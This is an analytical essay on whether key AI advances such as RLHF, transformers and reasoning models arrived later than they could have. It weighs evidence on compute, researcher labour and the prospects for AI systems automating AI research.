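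One objection to calling RLHF for language models inevitable is that few others did it in the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critics' main exception, Anthropic, was founded by people who had left OpenAI. DeepMind, another exception, trained a chatbot called Sparrow on human ratings and described it in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. But Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of that work, had also worked on the method at OpenAI. There are therefore few known cases of independent invention, which would be the best evidence that RLHF for language models was inevitable.

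Christiano may still be right, because he claims only that RLHF would have come eventually, which could be true even if it came late. He also describes making the opposite error, expecting methods to work earlier than they did. He thought some of the more ambitious methods that build on RLHF, such as having models debate each other, would start working with models much smaller than the full GPT-3, and he says he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred in size.

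In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, by Newton and Leibniz. They argued that inventions depend on what a culture already has, so once there are boats and steam engines, somebody will build a steamboat. Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), suggesting that even a discovery made by one person would usually have been made by others if they had not seen the result in print and stopped.

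Within ten months in 2018, four groups published language models that learned from large amounts of ordinary text before being adapted to particular tasks: ULMFiT, ELMo, OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, was a guest on Patel's (2026) *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to Zhang's (张) Chinese report on the episode, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, O'Neill called the step from learning through games to predicting the next token a flash of human intuition that no process of optimisation would have produced. Alec Radford, who took that step at OpenAI, may well have had unusual intuition about how far it would go. But three other groups were so close that the basic method would probably have appeared soon without him.

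Simultaneous discovery doesn't show that few ideas are missed, however. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made this point in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) by imagining a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples. The number of hands on any one apple follows the Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so the probability that $k$ people reach for it is

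$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-1}}{k!}$$

The prediction comes surprisingly close to the 264 multiple discoveries that Merton had collected.

| People who make the discovery | Expected, per 1,000 | Merton's count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | – |
| One | 368 | – |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

If the comparison is sound, more than a third of the ripe apples stay on the tree. Unlike the blindfolded pickers, real scientists often reach for the same apple on purpose, which might explain the excess in the last row and would leave even more apples unpicked. Merton's long list is therefore compatible with many feasible ideas going unnoticed for years.

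The economist Alex Tabarrok describes ideas that came later than they could have as "behind their time". One of his examples is experimental economics, which needs little more than volunteers, some money and a set of rules, yet became a field only in the twentieth century. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), Qing Ke, Emilio Ferrara and colleagues searched 22 million papers for ones that received few citations for years and then many. They found no clear line between these papers and the rest, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional.

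Long neglect doesn't prove that a paper could have been useful earlier. One of the most extreme cases is Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, which introduced a technique that is now standard for simplifying large tables of numbers. Such tables were rare in 1901, and so were machines to process them. Ogburn and Thomas could fairly have cited this example in support of their view.

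The AI cases divide in a similar way.

| Case | Idea | Success | What changed | Claim of earlier feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better digit reader | 1989 | 2022 rerun | Training methods | Strong for the old hardware |
| Diffusion | 2015 | 2020 | The training objective and network design | Fairly strong for 2016 or 2017 |
| Search in poker | 1950s, for chess | 2017 | Algorithms for hidden information | Plausible for about 2010 |
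| GPT-2 | 2003, for neural language models | 2019 | The transformer; confidence in scale | Weak for 2005 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2018, with the first GPT | 2022 | Know-how, compute and confidence | Strong for 2018, given full hindsight |
| RLHF for chatbots | 2017 | 2022 | Base models; a public product | Fairly strong for 2020 or 2021 |
| Universe | 2016 | 2024 | Pretrained models | Very weak |

Universe is the best fit for Ogburn and Thomas's account, because it failed while an ingredient was missing and its aim became practical soon after that ingredient arrived. GPT-2 mostly fits their account too. Diffusion is closest to Tabarrok's description.

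Brown considers the idea of combining search with a poker strategy long overdue, yet a second group, at the University of Alberta, independently did the same thing at almost the same time. Its program, DeepStack, was beating professionals by the end of 2016, weeks before Libratus did. When two groups develop the same idea at once, something they share has probably just changed. They may have gained a missing ingredient, or they may have dropped a belief that had been holding both of them back, in which case the idea was feasible earlier. The reasoning models that several companies released soon after o1 could be an example of such a change in belief.

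These cases can't show how late AI ideas are on average, because people chose them for being late, or in Universe's case for being early. Suppose 90 out of 100 ideas arrive one year after they become feasible, and the other ten arrive ten years after. The average delay is 1.9 years, but the average for a list of the famous late ones would be ten. Ideas that are feasible today but that nobody has found yet have no date of success, so any list leaves them out, which makes the average delay look shorter than it is.

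A fairer sample could include every technique used to build a current model and measure how long each took to appear after its last missing ingredient became available. Many of these delays would be short, and nobody asks about short delays. For example, Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI's first GPT, which depended on it, appeared in June 2018.

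## Compute, researchers and the speed of research

To find out whether an idea like the transformer helps, a laboratory has to train models with and without it and compare them. The compute available for experiments therefore limits how quickly the laboratory learns which ideas work. Patel's doubts about automated researchers depend on how tight this limit is.

Most of a laboratory's research compute goes to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for training that didn't directly shape a released model. The paper cites similar estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of fully open models.

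### What experiment compute buys

The most obvious benefit of having more compute and researchers is that the field can try each idea more times. If a good idea has a 35% chance of working in one attempt despite bugs and bad settings, it has an 88% chance of working in at least one of five independent attempts.

Repeating runs also helps researchers tell a real gain from luck. Suppose a new method adds two points to a test score, but luck typically moves the result of a single run by two points. A team that runs the old and new methods once each will see the better one score lower about 24% of the time. If the team averages eight runs of each, that happens about 2% of the time. Luck has a larger effect on small tests. Taylor complained to Interconnects that AIME has only tens of problems, so scores on it are very noisy.

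A team with enough chips can also manage without knowing the right settings. Three hyperparameters with five plausible values each make 125 combinations, and the team can run them all. A researcher with good intuition might narrow each hyperparameter to two values and need only eight runs. Greenblatt describes the first approach in *Ryan Greenblatt* as a way to "paper over" mistakes. But the same example shows why he expects skilled labour to help too, since good intuition makes 117 of the training runs unnecessary.

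Taylor goes further and calls compute "the big exponential that's underlying all of this". His example is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where about three laboratories reached gold-medal standard by different methods. He says someone looking back in twenty years might ignore the methods and say that compute had reached the necessary level. Over shorter periods he sees local bottlenecks, such as too few training environments for agents or too little room for long answers. He thinks disorganised laboratories can lose a year or two, which matters for careers but has little effect on the long-term trend.

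This supports Patel less than it first appears to. The delay before reasoning models was only about two years, short enough for Taylor's local bottlenecks to explain. The Olympiad results could also have arrived together because the laboratories had all learned from o1 and R1.

### Ideas that help more at large scale

Some ideas save the same share of compute at any scale, while others save more as training runs grow, so a small test understates their savings. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out how much of the progress in pretraining came from each kind. They started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

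The researchers trained small transformers, removed one newer component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the components saved less than half the compute. The separate savings, including the one from adopting the transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 because they partly overlapped.

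Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. To reach an easy error target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. They extended these trends to the compute of a notable 2023 model, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Change | Estimated efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
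|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 88% of the total, and both gains grow with compute. Chinchilla's rule would have been especially hard to discover with little compute, because the two ways of dividing compute were about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested. A laboratory comparing them on small models would have seen no reason to change.

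The 3,360 figure is a long extrapolation, because Gundlach and colleagues trained no transformer larger than 29 million parameters. It is also sensitive to how LSTMs would have scaled with years of careful tuning, which few people have attempted. The two large changes still accounted for most of the total when the researchers raised or lowered the measured difference in scaling by 25%. But they didn't study RL, so their results apply to reasoning models only by analogy.

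This record may also overstate how often good ideas need scale. Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories may have found ideas that need scale because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for any other kind. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips might search for different ideas and find them.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. About half needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2. About half could also have been developed under a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips.

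The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/7,500 of the compute for GPT-3, on a single machine with eight older chips. There is evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but on Gundlach and colleagues' trend it was already about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, large enough to notice in a small experiment. Researchers need large runs to discover an idea only if its gain is close to zero in small runs, as with Chinchilla's rule.

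Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations took almost no compute in total to develop, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a way to divide a model's training between chips, was developed on hardware about 600 times as fast as that used for the transformer.

These figures leave out much of the compute the research used. Barnett counted the experiments in published papers, so he missed failed runs and most of the later work that confirmed an idea at larger scale. He also left out RL and the rest of post-training. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. Researchers may have used more compute because they had it, rather than because their ideas required it.

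### How well smaller RL runs predict larger ones

For RL on language models, the most relevant evidence comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They did the work mainly at Meta and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics chip. They wanted to know whether the early part of a run predicts the rest, and found that a curve of this form fitted well:

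$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the share of new problems the model solves after compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the share it solves at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the share approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the share has risen halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ controls how steeply the share rises.

Two training methods can have different ceilings and speeds. Suppose both start at 30%. The quick method has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 65% but takes 4,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. With $B=1$ for both, the formula gives these scores.

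| GPU-hours | Quick method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 48% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 64% |

A team with only 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong method. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this. Using larger batches of problems, or letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed learning at first but raised the level of performance the model could eventually reach. A team in 2022 that tried longer answers in a short run could therefore have concluded that longer answers made training worse.

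Numerical errors can also lower the ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the model's output layer in 32-bit precision, as MiniMax had done to fix such errors, raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Without this fix, a team could have mistaken the lower plateau for the limit of RL. The fix mattered much less once Khatri and colleagues had combined it with their other improvements, at least on the smaller of their two models, so a detail can look unimportant when the rest of the recipe is good.

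The team's predictions were accurate. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the model's score at 100,000, and one fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours on a larger model matched its score at 45,000. But the team had to complete half of the first run and about a third of the second to make these predictions. The team also excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, because including them made the fits less stable. When the team ran the same recipe three times, the estimated ceilings varied by about 0.02.

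*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the method again and found its predictions highly reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but more variable in coding and planning. It also notes that the ceiling usually becomes visible only very late, beyond most teams' budgets. Researchers therefore still can't choose an RL method on small models and trust it on much larger ones, as they routinely do in pretraining, and in 2022 they had even less evidence to guide them.

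### Researchers and compute as two inputs

Whether compute limits research depends on how easily researchers can replace it. Economists often describe two such inputs with a formula called a constant-elasticity production function:

$$Y=\left(aL^r+(1-a)K^r\right)^{1/r},\qquad s=\frac{1}{1-r}$$

$Y$ is the amount of effective research, $L$ is labour, $K$ is experiment compute, and $a$ is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution, $s$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At $s=0$, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. At $s=1$, the formula becomes $Y=L^aK^{1-a}$. When $s$ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute quite well, for example by designing better experiments.

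The table shows how much research increases when labour grows and compute stays the same, with $a=0.5$ and both inputs starting at 1.

| Elasticity $s$ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | 266 times |

At $s=0.5$, no number of researchers can more than double the output. But with a low elasticity, either compute or labour can be the scarce input. If the laboratory instead starts with ten units of compute and one of labour, ten times the labour raises its output 5.5-fold at the same elasticity, because it had too few people with good ideas to make full use of its chips.

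The weights matter too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes $s=1$ for research in general and gives labour a weight of 0.7, based on its share of research spending, so ten times the labour produces five times the research. AI laboratories spend proportionally more on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that weight, ten times the labour produces only 2.2 times the research.

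Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $s$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that time. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, they presumably found the two easy to exchange. With $w$ for wages and $p$ for the price of compute, the relationship is

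$$\ln\frac{K}{L}=s\ln\frac{w}{p}+\text{constant}$$

This gave an estimate of 2.58, which would make researchers a good substitute for compute.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest current model, a laboratory should count experiments rather than operations. The number it can run is

$$E=x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

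where $K_{\text{training}}$ is the compute for training the company's models and $x$ allows for experiments that are smaller but still informative. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, $x$ is 1,000. The price of a single operation fell, but models grew so fast that each near-full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. With this change, the estimate of $s$ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but statistically this one is indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

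Neither figure deserves much confidence. They rest on 27 yearly observations from four companies, and the staff counts include people who do no research. The weakest input is research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. In their second version, this assumption fixes the number of experiments in advance, although that number is one of the two inputs they are studying. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs, though Epoch AI defines the categories differently. A wrong ratio would not matter if it were constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

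Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get, then compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Patel's argument, premise by premise

Patel's first premise is that capable people soon reach a feasible advance if breakthroughs depend mainly on intelligence. This holds only if enough of them work on the advance and can test their ideas. About a dozen people began the work on o1, and slow progress by a group that size is weak evidence about what ten thousand equally skilled people could do.

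He also assumes that RL on chains of thought was feasible with much less compute than laboratories had when it finally worked. That is right for the final run. On GPT-3, it would have added a few percent to the training compute, and Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of its base model's pretraining compute. But a team without the recipe also needs compute to find it. If the search used nine times as much compute as the final run, in line with OpenAI's overall split in 2024, the project would have used over a third as much compute as pretraining the base model. Few laboratories would have spent that much on an unproven idea, though they could have stopped the search early if the results were poor.

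In 2022, many capable researchers were trying to make models reason, but very few had a strong base model, enough chips and permission to use both for reinforcement learning.

The advance also followed a very large growth in compute, as Patel says, but the number of researchers was growing nearly as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that leading laboratories' total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, staff would grow four- to ninefold over two years and computing power about elevenfold. The timing therefore fits an explanation based on skilled labour almost as well as one based on compute.

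So the delay doesn't prove Patel's conclusion that breakthroughs depend mainly on things other than intelligence. His doubt about automated researchers could still be justified, because it depends on the narrower claim that researchers are a poor substitute for experiment compute.

### What automated researchers could add

Slow progress in the past has three possible readings, and they lead to different expectations about AI systems that do AI research.

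| Reading of past progress | Effect of many AI researchers without more compute | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence helps little | Small, however good they are | Strong and weak models get similar results from the same number of experiments |
| Skilled labour was scarce | Large once they match the best people | Gains rise sharply as the models' judgement improves |
| Compute was the limit | Small after an initial gain | Progress follows the number of chips, even when good ideas are plentiful |

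The idea that intelligence helps little fits the evidence worst. When Prime Intellect compared models on the speedrun, the stronger ones did much better even when they ran the same number of experiments. But those experiments were small and quick, so the comparison can't show whether a shortage of skill or of compute limits the largest runs.

Patel's own account of those runs suggests that skill was scarce. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, he said that large training runs seem to fail because of subtle bugs, and that working out what has gone wrong depends on "the taste of extremely few humans". If so, more people with that ability would have sped up progress even without more chips. Greenblatt replied that finding bugs should be among the easier skills to train into a model. A developer can plant a bug in a training program, ask the model to find it, and check the answer, and most bugs probably show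 up without much compute.

Greenblatt thinks current systems can already match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but that mediocre researchers don't help much. On this view, we can't use the modest gains so far to predict what will happen when AI systems match the best people.

He estimates that five years of AI progress in a single year, without the usual growth in compute, would need about eight years' worth of improvement in algorithms. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, that is a gain of $3^8$, or about 6,600-fold. As models became more efficient, the same chips could run more copies of them, so the supply of AI labour would grow. But if $s$ is around 0.5, those copies could at most double the research done with a given amount of experiment compute.

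Whitfill and Wu's formula for the number of experiments suggests two ways a laboratory might get round this. It can reduce $K_{\text{training}}$ by building smaller models, so that each near-full-size experiment needs less compute. Greenblatt says laboratories already do this, accepting a worse final model in return for faster learning. He sees it as one reason why the price of a million output tokens rose only from about $30 for GPT-4 to about $50 for Mythos. A laboratory can also raise $x$ by predicting the results of large runs from smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu treat $x$ as fixed, which would be wrong if AI systems became better than people at such predictions.

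How far that can go is uncertain. Published predictions for RL extend only two or three times beyond the data. A laboratory gets only a few tries at large experiments, and Greenblatt himself says that decisions about them are the hardest part of AI research to check, and so the most likely to hold AI systems back. He expects enough of what AI systems learn on smaller tasks to carry over to these decisions, but nobody has shown this at the largest scale.

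The evidence from 2026 is mostly about how much AI helps people who are still in charge. Cunningham and colleagues collected the main figures:

- In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about four times with Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
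- In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Most of these figures come from companies describing their own products, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. People can also misjudge their own productivity. A METR trial in 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Still, the figures all point to an increase, and OpenAI would be unlikely to divert so much compute from experiments to AI labour unless it expected the labour to be worth more.

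Making researchers faster doesn't speed up research by the same factor. If the fourfold gain were real and applied to all research labour, the two-input formula with $a=0.5$ and fixed compute would give 1.6 times as much research at $s=0.5$, twice as much at $s=1$ and 2.25 times as much at $s=2$.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the feedback between AI and research would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In this feedback loop, better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating if the product of these three effects exceeds 1.

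Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They took the effect of research effort on algorithms as 1, because both had been growing about threefold a year, and the effect of algorithms on capability as 6.5. For the loop to be strong enough, each extra point on the index must then add at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. A fourfold gain in research effort over those 16 points is only 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have required about a ninefold gain. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough.

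The conclusion depends heavily on the speed of algorithmic progress. One estimate they list, which also covers training after pretraining, is tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate, the same calculation requires only about 7% a point, so the reported 9% would be enough. If the fourfold gain in labour only doubled total research, as in the example with $s=1$, the effect would be about 4% a point, which is too little on either estimate. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.
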